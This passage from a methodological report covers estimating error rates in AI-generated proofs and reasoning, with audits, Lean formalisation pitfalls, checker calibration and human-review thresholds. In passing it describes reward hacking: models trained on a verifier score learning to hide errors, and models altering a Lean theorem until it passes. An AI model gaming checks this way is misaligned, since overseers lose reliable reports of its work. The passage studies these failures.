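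The withdrawals count as three errors when estimating the chance that a given paper is affected, because three papers are unsound. But the model made only one mistake, in one paper, and the other two inherited it. The estimate's uncertainty depends on the number of independent mistakes. Three independent errors would give a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number, while one error gives 0.03 to 5.6. Treating the linked papers as independent makes the estimate look much more precise than it is.

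### Selection before release

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the release covers about 9% of them. The other attempts may have produced no proof or a proof that failed a check.

Suppose the model had finished 1,000 proofs, 600 of them wrong, and that checks before release removed 95% of the wrong proofs and 5% of the sound ones. The company would publish 380 sound proofs and 30 wrong ones, so about 7% of the published proofs would be wrong. Someone who gave the same model a similar problem and took its first proof would have a 60% chance of getting a wrong one. Both base rates are correct, but the 7% applies only to proofs that passed the checks. A user who applies it to unfiltered output will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than eight.

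The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 raise the same problem more strongly, since OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection. Willison (2026), in a blog post on the announcement, points out that OpenAI said each success cost under $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

### Blind refereeing

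The First Proof project avoids most of this selection. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published, and AI systems try to prove them.

The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said at least five of the ten had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. If it had favoured the other five from the start, outside readers had overturned one of its six favoured proofs in under a week. Five out of ten is not a base rate for single attempts, because OpenAI's staff had picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

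For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and three academic systems that call public models many times per problem. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. A proof needed only "minor revisions" if a specialist could fix its errors so reliably that nobody would have to review the correction. "Major revisions" meant significant repair work, and "rejected" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. Their editorial decisions add up as follows:

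| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| **All 39 solutions** | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

If the last two columns count as failures, 22 of 39 proofs failed, or 56%. Without Momus, whose developers reported a technical fault during the run, 13 of 29 failed, or 45%. These are approximate rates of uncorrected error. The rate of chain errors is probably higher, since some proofs that needed minor revisions contained mathematical slips, while others only lacked citations.

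Five of the rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, so a reader would hardly need an estimate of their chance of error. Excluding those five, 17 of 34 solutions failed.

The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of results, because the four systems were not independent. Three of them relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and all four failed on problem 4 and passed on problem 7. ChatGPT alone failed on five of ten problems, which is compatible with a true failure rate from 19% to 81%. Some grades were close calls, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ChatGPT's score as four to five. The problems were also deliberately hard, and several public models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5, had failed on all ten in preliminary tests.

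The referees repeatedly found that the systems treated routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove, but the cited paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would struggle to find. An auditor who checked ten random steps of such a proof would probably find them all correct, so the only reliable way to grade it is to read the whole proof, or at least its hardest steps.

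### Proofs that an AI verifier had passed

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini on 700 problems marked "open" in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier narrowed the results, and human experts judged what remained. Of the 200 candidate proofs the experts could grade, 137 (68.5%) were flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had intended.

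Of the proofs that had passed an automatic check, 68.5% were unsound and 93.5% did not solve the problem. Passing the check evidently does not make a proof trustworthy when nearly all the candidates are wrong to begin with.

The model's true success rate could be higher than 13 in 700, because the verifier may have discarded some correct proofs that no expert saw. However, eight of the 13 problems labeled open already had solutions in the literature, so the count overstates how many open problems the model solved. The study dates from January 2026, and current models would probably do better.

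### An audit that found no confirmed error

All the main results in *Ten advances* have Lean proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of the ten accompanying chapters and found that no confirmed substantive error in a main result had survived.

Three chapters had only one assessment each, and the assessments varied in depth. Some assessors recomputed constants and lemmas, while others focused on the structure of the argument or whether it matched the Lean statement. For chapter 8, on a conjecture about volumes, one of two assessors asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. This assessor neither confirmed nor ruled out an error. The Lean proof establishes the formal theorem, so the doubt concerns the written argument.

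Anyone computing a base rate should keep such cases separate. The count here is 0 flawed chapters out of 10 if chapter 8 is treated as sound, or 1 out of 10 if it is treated as flawed. Even if ten perfect audits found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten proofs would still be sound 5% of the time.

The audit also produced a false alarm. An early review of chapter 6 reported that a condition used the wrong probability. The manuscript had a bar over one symbol, which made it the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewers withdrew the objection, which was plausible given the altered formula but did not apply to the real one. Sienicki and Sienicki worked on that review and state that they are not independent of the assessments they summarise.

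### From an audit to a base rate

| Proofs | Selection before the audit | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Erdős problems | Passed an AI verifier | 68.5% of 200 |
| First Proof, second batch | None after the problems were set | 56% of 39 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Results from about 9% of problems tried | At least 0.4% of 722 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Ten chosen successes, all with Lean proofs | None confirmed |

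None of these figures transfers directly to another model or task. The First Proof figure is the best guide for someone with an unfiltered proof of a hard research problem, though it comes from models that are several months old. For most other purposes, a user has to run a small audit:

1. Define the population: the same model, the same kind of question, and the same filtering as the chains whose risk is in question.
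2. Draw a random sample, without looking at the outputs first.
3. Decide in advance whether to count chain errors, uncorrected errors or answer errors.
4. Have experts read each chain without seeing the model's stated confidence.
5. Group chains that share a mistake, and list unresolved cases separately.
6. Correct the result for the experts' own errors.

For the last step, let b be the true share of flawed chains, m the experts' miss rate and r their false rejection rate. The share of chains that they reject is

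f = b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × r

which gives

b = (f − r) / (1 − m − r)

If experts reject 30 of 100 chains, miss 20% of flawed ones and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, the base rate of flawed chains is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.75, or 33%. The 95% interval for the rejection rate runs from 21% to 40%, so the base rate could be from about 22% to 47%. That range does not account for uncertainty in the experts' two error rates, which are hard to measure. One way to estimate them is to have a second group of experts examine some of the same chains in more detail. Nie and colleagues re-examined solutions that experts had marked as valid and found that the experts' misses were not negligible.

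One can also calculate the per-step error rate from an audited base rate instead of guessing it. If half of all 500-step chains contain an uncorrected error, that corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.14% per step (ln 2/500). This is close to the 0.1% in the running example, although the 0.1% also includes errors the model later repairs. One could use the 0.14% rate for somewhat shorter or longer chains of the same kind.

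### What a Lean check settles

A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. A relatively small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, given the axioms.

Length matters much less for formally checked proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Even at one error per million lines, an unchecked text of that length would almost certainly contain an error, but Lean checks every line. Longer proofs do take more computing resources to check. The blogger at Xena ran out of computer memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the code.

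Some technical risks remain. The kernel is software, and Lean has had at least one soundness bug. A file can also contain extra axioms, or the placeholder "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. People can search for both automatically. These risks are small compared with the chance that Lean has checked a different statement from the one in the paper. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a proof that the kernel accepts from a proof of the intended theorem.

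### When Lean proves a different statement

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A direct translation into Lean that uses "natural numbers" in place of "positive whole numbers" compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the statement, because no proof exists. A mistake that weakens a theorem is more dangerous. If the translation adds an assumption or leaves out the hardest case, a proof may be easier to find, and Lean will accept that proof.

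This limits how much a successful proof can show about whether its formal statement is right. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the blogger had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The blogger considers the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem false, but weaker evidence against one that makes it too easy to prove.

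In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them (13%) the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered the main theorems, and some of the formalisations seem to have been unfinished.

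If a reader knows only that a paper has Lean code, there is therefore about a 13% chance that the code does not cover the main theorem. In those cases, the proof is as likely to be flawed as an unchecked one. For example, if a fifth of unchecked proofs in the release were flawed, the risk of a flawed proof in a paper with Lean code would be 0.13 × 0.20, or 2.6%. When the definitions are standard, reading the formal statement can remove most of that risk in a few minutes.

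Careful experts also get formal statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found errors in 11 of the 50 translations (22%), which the researchers confirmed and fixed. By October 2026, contributors to FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections to mistranslated statements. That is about 14 corrections per 100 statements, but the share of statements with errors may differ, because one statement can need several corrections and some errors may remain.

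The audit also found that in seven of the 50 original papers, the published theorem was false as written because an assumption was missing. One theorem gives an upper limit proportional to log ℓ for a quantity that is always positive, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0. Nearly all of these omissions were trivial, and specialists would have supplied the assumption without noticing. But counting every false statement as an error would give these human-written papers a failure rate of at least 14%, so a base rate for AI proofs means little without the standard that the auditors applied.

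### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe the general problem by distinguishing the *claim* an author asserts, the *artefact* a tool checks, and the *verdict* the tool returns. Lean's verdict on the artefact is almost completely reliable, but Lean does not check whether the artefact matches the claim. The false alarm over chapter 6 came from the same kind of mismatch, because the reviewer had correctly criticised a formula that was not in the manuscript.

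Using AI to translate a claim into Lean can make the formal version less faithful to the original. A model that keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it can succeed either by proving the theorem or by changing it. Eigner and colleagues cite work by Bastounis and colleagues on a formalisation of a claimed result about fluid equations, in which one Lean estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the text had m + 4. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can detect every unfaithful translation, but a competent reader can still check most individual statements.

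Eigner and colleagues suggest two tests. One is to translate the artefact literally back into ordinary language and compare it with the claim. The other is to remove or change an assumption that should matter and rerun the check. If the proof still passes, it never used that assumption, and the formal statement may not mean what it seems to. Agreement between AI models is weak evidence here too, because they can share a misreading.

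Even when the Lean statement faithfully captures the original claim, the Lean proof may take a different route from the written one. Such a proof shows that the conclusion is right but leaves open whether the written chain contains an error. Someone who wants to reuse the method, or to estimate how often the model reasons soundly, still has to check the written reasoning.

Most reasoning outside mathematics has no equivalent of a formal proof that captures the whole claim. Software comes closest, but tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Eigner and colleagues note that when researchers made the tests in a standard programming benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of previously passing solutions failed. In statistics, a program can correctly compute a p-value from the wrong subset of the data, and a simulation can accurately solve equations that omit a process that matters.

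An argument that a drug caused a patient's symptoms, or that a contract permits a sale, depends on facts about the world and on words without exact definitions. A tool can check the dates and arithmetic, but someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The base rate of errors in such chains can therefore come only from human audits or later outcomes. In many cases, the outcome of the alternative is never known, such as how an untreated patient would have responded to treatment.

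## Combining the signals into one probability

A base rate from an audit is the same for every comparable chain. To estimate the risk for one chain, a user has to adjust that rate using the other signals. Bayes' rule gives the size of each adjustment if the user knows how often each signal appears in flawed chains and in sound ones.

### The procedure

1. Choose a reference class, such as one model's proofs of similar length and difficulty, and take its base rate from an audit.
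2. Convert each signal into a *likelihood ratio*: how often it appears in flawed chains, divided by how often it appears in sound ones.
3. Convert the base rate into odds, multiply by the likelihood ratios, and convert the result back into a probability.
4. Compare the estimates with labelled chains and recalibrate them.

Suppose 20% of chains in the reference class are flawed, meaning they contain an uncorrected error. The prior odds that a chain is flawed are then 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A checker that misses 40% of flawed chains and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones passes the chain. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.40/0.95 = 0.42, so the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.105, a probability of 9.5%.

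Counting chains gives the same result. Of 1,000 chains, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. The checker passes 80 of the flawed ones and 760 of the sound ones, so 80 of the 840 chains that pass, or 9.5%, are flawed. A rejection by this checker is much stronger evidence than a pass. If it had rejected the chain, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.60/0.05 = 12 and the risk 75%.

The user can group the values of a signal such as stated confidence into ranges. If half of the flawed chains and three-quarters of the sound ones come with a stated confidence above 95%, a confidence in that range has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. The user should not count a signal again if it helped to define the reference class. For example, a base rate from 500-step chains already accounts for their length.

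The choice of reference class can matter more than the check. If 80% of the chains in the class contain an error, the same pass still leaves a 63% chance of one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar formula for a checker that never rejects a right answer, and concludes that false passes are most dangerous on problems where the model is weakest.

### When checks share their mistakes

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier signals into account. Suppose a second check also passes the chain. If it is independent of the first, it has the same likelihood ratio. If it is the same checker run again, it might pass 90% of the flawed chains it passed the first time and 98% of the sound ones, so the second pass would barely change the odds.

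| Second check | Missed chains that pass again | Sound chains that pass again | Likelihood ratio | Risk after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 4.2% |
| Same checker | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 8.8% |

The repeat lowers the risk only from 9.5% to 8.8%. If the flawed chains that pass twice would pass every time, further passes would not lower it any more. Treating ten passes as independent would give an estimated risk below 0.01%.

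A model's check of its own work may be even less useful. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as checkers and found that self-checks improved results the least, while checks by a model from a different family improved them the most. Qwen3 models checked themselves unprompted in 96% of their answers, so the base rate for such a model already reflects one round of self-checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, found that the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had written the answer itself.

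Majority voting among checks can make a pass weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used stored verdicts from eight model judges to compare one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such choices. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%, and 95.5% of right ones, up from 93.1%. The likelihood ratio of a pass (wrong to right) rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, and voting reinforces a mistake that most judges make. On GPQA's science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled the majority, nine votes cut the ratio by about 30%.

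Repeated checks are more useful if a chain is rejected when any of them finds an error. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule with GPT-5-mini on 300 solutions to olympiad problems. Their most efficient version makes up to seven checks, first of the whole proof and then of its halves and quarters. Their figures imply that the miss rate fell from about 32% with one check to 16%, while the false rejection rate rose from 8% to 14%. If 20% of chains contain an error, the probability that a chain that passes contains one would be 8.1% after one check and 4.4% after the full procedure. If the seven checks had made independent errors, it would have been below 0.1%. The reported false rejection rates are probably too high, because half of the 20 falsely rejected solutions that the researchers reviewed contained serious errors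 that the original graders had missed.

Different models also share mistakes, though combining them found more planted errors than repeating one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on judges that choose the better of two responses. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

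independent votes. Ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. This measures independent information, though, and the three leading models still had the more accurate majority vote.

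When one system makes an error with high confidence, other systems seem especially likely to make it too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated 96% of the errors that another type of model made most confidently, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The safest way to handle dependence is to measure it. A user can run both checkers on the same labelled chains, find the share of flawed chains and the share of sound chains that pass both, and use the ratio of those shares directly. With more signals, there are too many combinations to count, but a logistic regression can estimate a weight for each signal. Signals that largely repeat each other will get smaller weights.

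*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule that needs no base rate. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The user accepts a claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which limits the share of false claims accepted to at most δ. With q = 0.4 and δ = 5%, four passes are enough. If q rises to 0.9 after the first pass because the checker keeps missing the same errors, the user needs 21 passes in total. The rule does not limit the share of accepted claims that are false.

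### Recalibration and the labels it needs

Even when likelihood ratios are multiplied carefully, the resulting probability is usually somewhat inaccurate, and overlapping signals tend to make it too extreme. Recalibration replaces each estimate with one that matches how often labelled chains with similar estimates contained an error. The common methods work on the log-odds of the estimate p, x = ln(p/(1 − p)).

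*Temperature scaling* divides x by a constant T, which pulls estimates towards 50% if T is above 1. A *logistic fit*, also called Platt scaling, replaces x with ax + b, so it can also move every estimate up or down. Temperature scaling is a logistic fit without b (*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, 2026). *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases.

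That missing constant matters when estimates are on the wrong side of 50%. If a method estimates a 10% risk for chains that are flawed 60% of the time, no temperature can raise the estimate above 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports such a case on school science questions, where temperature scaling reduced Gemma3-1B's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262 and a logistic fit reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression was about as accurate as the logistic fit, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into five, so a reviewer who wants to check the riskiest chains first would lose much of the ranking.

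More flexible methods need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labelled items per type of question each method needed for the same improvement:

| Method | What it can adjust | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | How extreme the estimates are | 10 |
| Logistic fit | Also their overall level | 20 |
| Isotonic regression | Any shape that keeps the order | 80 |

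With 40 or more labels, the logistic fit did better than temperature scaling (an error of 0.046 against 0.078 with 320 labels). For answers to mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found large improvements with 50 labels, although two sets of school problems needed more. A logistic fit on 50 to 100 labelled chains is therefore a reasonable default.

A hundred labeled chains are too few to measure a checker's miss rate precisely, because only the flawed chains count towards it. At a 20% base rate, a random sample of 100 contains about 20 flawed chains. If the checker misses eight of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 19% to 64%, and the 9.5% risk in the example could be from 5% to 14%. Estimating the miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 flawed chains, which means labeling about 460 chains in all.

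### A test with 100 labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested recalibration on step scores in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). They tested FxAI-DM, a model built by their company, FuturixAI. Given a question with fixed options, such as whether a step is correct, FxAI-DM returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They compared these probabilities with the ordinary token probabilities of the model it was built from, using the expert-marked solutions in ProcessBench.

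| Step scores | Calibration error, no labels | With 100 labelled solutions | Brier score with 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |
| Ordinary token probabilities | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |

The labels removed most of the calibration error from both sets of scores but left the ranking unchanged, so FxAI-DM still had the better Brier score.

An error of 0.011 per step is excellent for judging single steps but far too large for multiplying the scores over a 500-step chain. Estimating the probability for the whole chain therefore requires separate labels that record whether each chain contains an error.

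Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested a scalar reward model, which gives each response a single score. The model is trained only to score preferred responses above rejected ones, so its scores need not match how often answers are right. When they converted the scores into probabilities of a right answer, the average prediction was 0.90, but the true rate was 0.47. Using a hundred labels, they reduced the calibration error from 0.455 to 0.073.

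They then fitted FxAI-DM on mathematics answers and applied the same fit to other subjects:

| Questions | Calibration error before | After the mathematics fit | After 100 labels from the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General academic (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 |

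The fit transferred to every subject except code, where it helped slightly but left a large error. When FxAI-DM gave a program more than a 90% chance of being right, the program was right only 74% of the time, probably because a model that reads code without running it misses rare failures. The transfer seems specific to FxAI-DM, because the same procedure worsened the calibration of ordinary token probabilities in all four subjects.

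### How a good estimate goes bad

A fit usually holds for new chains of the same kind, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found, but a new model or task can change both the base rate and the likelihood ratios. Iyengar compared 17 models by running their programs through a fixed set of tests. Among the wrong programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. *Hard2Verify* (2025) likewise found that checkers caught a weaker model's mathematical errors more easily. A developer who upgrades the model may therefore see fewer errors but miss a larger share of them.

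A change in the checker's pass rate or in the spread of scores is an early warning that the probability estimates may have become unreliable, and detecting it requires no labels. Labeling new chains tests the estimates directly. If the average estimate for 100 new chains is 10%, about 10 should contain errors, and 20 would be far outside normal variation.

*Harder problems* cause the same trouble even if the model and subject stay the same. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted FxAI-DM on answers that were right 36% of the time. On problems that another model mostly failed, FxAI-DM estimated that model's answers had a 28% chance of being right on average, but only 17% were right. On a broader set of problems, its estimates were slightly too low. A fixed fit would be expected to make such errors when the base rate changes.

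If only the base rate of flawed chains has changed, a user can correct the estimate by multiplying its odds by the new base odds and dividing by the old ones. When the base rate rises from 20% to 50%, an estimate of 9.5% becomes 30%. To detect the problem, a user has to check calibration separately for easy and hard questions, because a method that estimates a 20% risk for every chain will look perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two if the true risks are 5% on easy questions and 35% on hard ones.

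*Keeping only the chains that score best* causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 questions and always fails the other 20. With one attempt per question, the example's checker passes 76 sound chains and 8 flawed ones, so 9.5% of the passes are flawed. Now let the model retry each question until a chain passes, up to five attempts, with the checker judging each attempt independently. Nearly all 80 solvable questions now produce a sound chain that passes, but 18 of the other 20 produce a flawed one that passes, so the flawed share rises to 19%. The checker's accuracy is unchanged, but each hard question has up to five chances to produce a false pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes the same effect when developers collect training examples by sampling many attempts.

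Choosing the chain with the highest score also favours wrong chains that the scorer rates too highly. On GPQA, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined score from a set of checkers was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when choosing among answers that a single judge accepted. Calibration on a random sample of all chains would not reveal this problem. To detect it, the user has to label some of the selected chains and check whether their error rate exceeds their average estimated probability of error.

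Training a model to maximize the score can do more damage, because it rewards anything that raises the score, including hiding errors. If the miss rate in the example rose from 40% to 80%, a chain that passed would still have a 17% chance of containing an error, barely below the base rate. The problem would show up as an average score that keeps rising while accuracy stays flat or falls.

Agnihotri and Kapoor looked for this pattern while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with FxAI-DM's estimates as the reward. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average estimate stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, so the model showed no sign of exploiting the score. Its answers to test questions grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but they grew just as much when the reward came from the answer key, so the added length doesn't suggest exploitation. This was one short run with a small model,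 and a longer run could turn out differently. The researchers could track the gap only because every problem had a known answer. With proofs, someone would have to audit new samples throughout training.

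## Deciding how much human review an output gets

An estimate of the risk of error is useful if it helps someone decide what to do with an output. Usually they choose between acting on it immediately and sending it to a person for review (escalation). The minimum risk that justifies a review depends mainly on the resources the review takes compared with the harm an error would cause.

### The escalation rule

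Let r be the probability that the output is wrong, c the cost of a review and L the loss from acting on a wrong output. Acting without review costs r × L on average. If reviewers catch and correct every error, a review costs c and nothing more. Review is therefore cheaper when

r > c / L

If a review costs $50 and an error costs $2,000, the review is worth it when the probability of an error is above 2.5%. The expected loss is $80 at a 4% risk but only $20 at 1%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the same rule as a minimum probability of being right, 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. Here that minimum is 97.5%. They prove that no other threshold has a lower average cost if the estimates are perfectly calibrated.

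If reviewers catch only a share k of errors, a review reduces the expected loss by only k × r × L, and the threshold rises to c/(kL). Catching half of the errors, for example, raises it from 2.5% to 5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead assumes that every item has the same error probability after review, whatever its risk was before. If that probability is 1%, the threshold is 2.5% + 1% = 3.5%. This assumption suits mistakes that the review itself introduces, such as mistyping a corrected figure, while a fixed catch rate suits reviewers who overlook existing errors.

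Both versions imply that worse reviewers should review less, because each review achieves less. When errors have serious consequences, improving the reviews may make more sense.

The rule must use the probability of the error that causes the loss. In the running example, the 500-step chain has a 39% chance of containing an error but only a 16% chance of ending in a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs $200, the threshold for review is 25%, so someone who used the 39% figure would pay for a review that isn't worth the money.

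The rule also helps decide whether another automatic check is worth running. In the earlier example, passing an independent second check lowered a chain's risk from 9.5% to 4.2%, while passing the same check again lowered it only to 8.8%. With a 5% threshold, only the independent check can avoid a human review. With a 2.5% threshold, neither can, because the chain needs a review whatever the result.

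If reviewers catch half of the errors, reviewing every such chain costs about $145 on average, $50 for the review and $95 for the errors they miss. Running the independent check and reviewing only the chains it rejects costs about $138, so the check is worth at most about $7 per chain.

### The cost of a biased estimate

An estimator that puts every risk 5 percentage points too low has the same effect as a threshold that is 5 points too high. With a threshold of 2.5%, the user reviews only chains with a true risk above 7.5%. A chain with a 7% risk goes unreviewed, at an expected loss of $140, which is $90 more than the cost of a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the average cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If risks are spread evenly around the threshold, doubling the bias roughly quadruples the extra cost, because twice as many chains get the wrong decision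 and the average extra cost of each one doubles.

Overestimating the chance of an error wastes at most the $50 review, but underestimating it can cost up to $1,950 per chain, which is the loss from the error minus the price of the review that would have prevented it. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol answered from evidence with 98% confidence, about 18% of its answers were wrong. A user who trusted the implied 2% risk would skip the review and lose an average of $360 per answer.

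### Letting the model decide

Some developers leave the decision to the model, which then applies its own threshold. To find these thresholds, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models yes-or-no predictions to make, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model also received a rule of thumb and its accuracy on such cases. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied this accuracy and estimated the level at which each model escalated half the time.

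| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the right confidence threshold is 75%, and none of the models was close to it. The researchers had not told the models any costs in these runs, so the thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, but they show that a model's default is arbitrary and can differ greatly even between two models from the same developer. If a review costs $50 and an error costs $2,000, GPT-5-mini's default would let many outputs with a 40% risk of error through without review.

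Stating the costs helped mainly when the model also reasoned about them. With a cost ratio of four, Qwen3.5-9B chose the lower-cost option 62% of the time by default, 64% when given the ratio, 62% when it reasoned first, and 79% with both. For GPT-5-mini, the combination raised the figure from 65% to 87%.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on examples that write out the cost calculation worked better still. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on a kind of question it had not seen in training. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. The calculation is evidently easy to teach, and the hard part is getting the probability. A developer can therefore put the comparison with c/L in ordinary code and use the model only as one source of evidence about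 the risk.

The models estimated their own accuracy unreliably. When they had no accuracy figure, their escalation rates implied overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on comment moderation. A threshold based on the averages would send far too many loans and far too few comments to review.

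### Setting a threshold from labelled outputs

When the harm from an error is hard to put in money, a user can choose a tolerable loss of accuracy and set a confidence threshold that keeps the loss within that limit. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no reasoning. JEV judged which of two answers was better. If its confidence was below the threshold, the pair went to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that costs about 277 times as much per judgment. The same method can be used to choose a threshold for sending outputs to a person instead of another model.

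For each possible threshold, the researchers simulated the combined system on n labelled pairs. A pair counts as +1 if the combined system is right and GPT-6 alone is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. They then looked for the threshold with the least escalation that loses no more than two percentage points. The simple version requires the average of these scores, d, to be at least −0.02. The stricter version requires

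d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of the difference, which the true value should fall below only about 5% of the time. In one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.90 lost two pairs and gained none. It passes the simple test exactly, but the pessimistic estimate is a loss of 4.3 points, so it fails the stricter one.

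To see how many labels this takes, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from 1,850 labelled pairs, chose a threshold on each sample and tested it on the remaining pairs.

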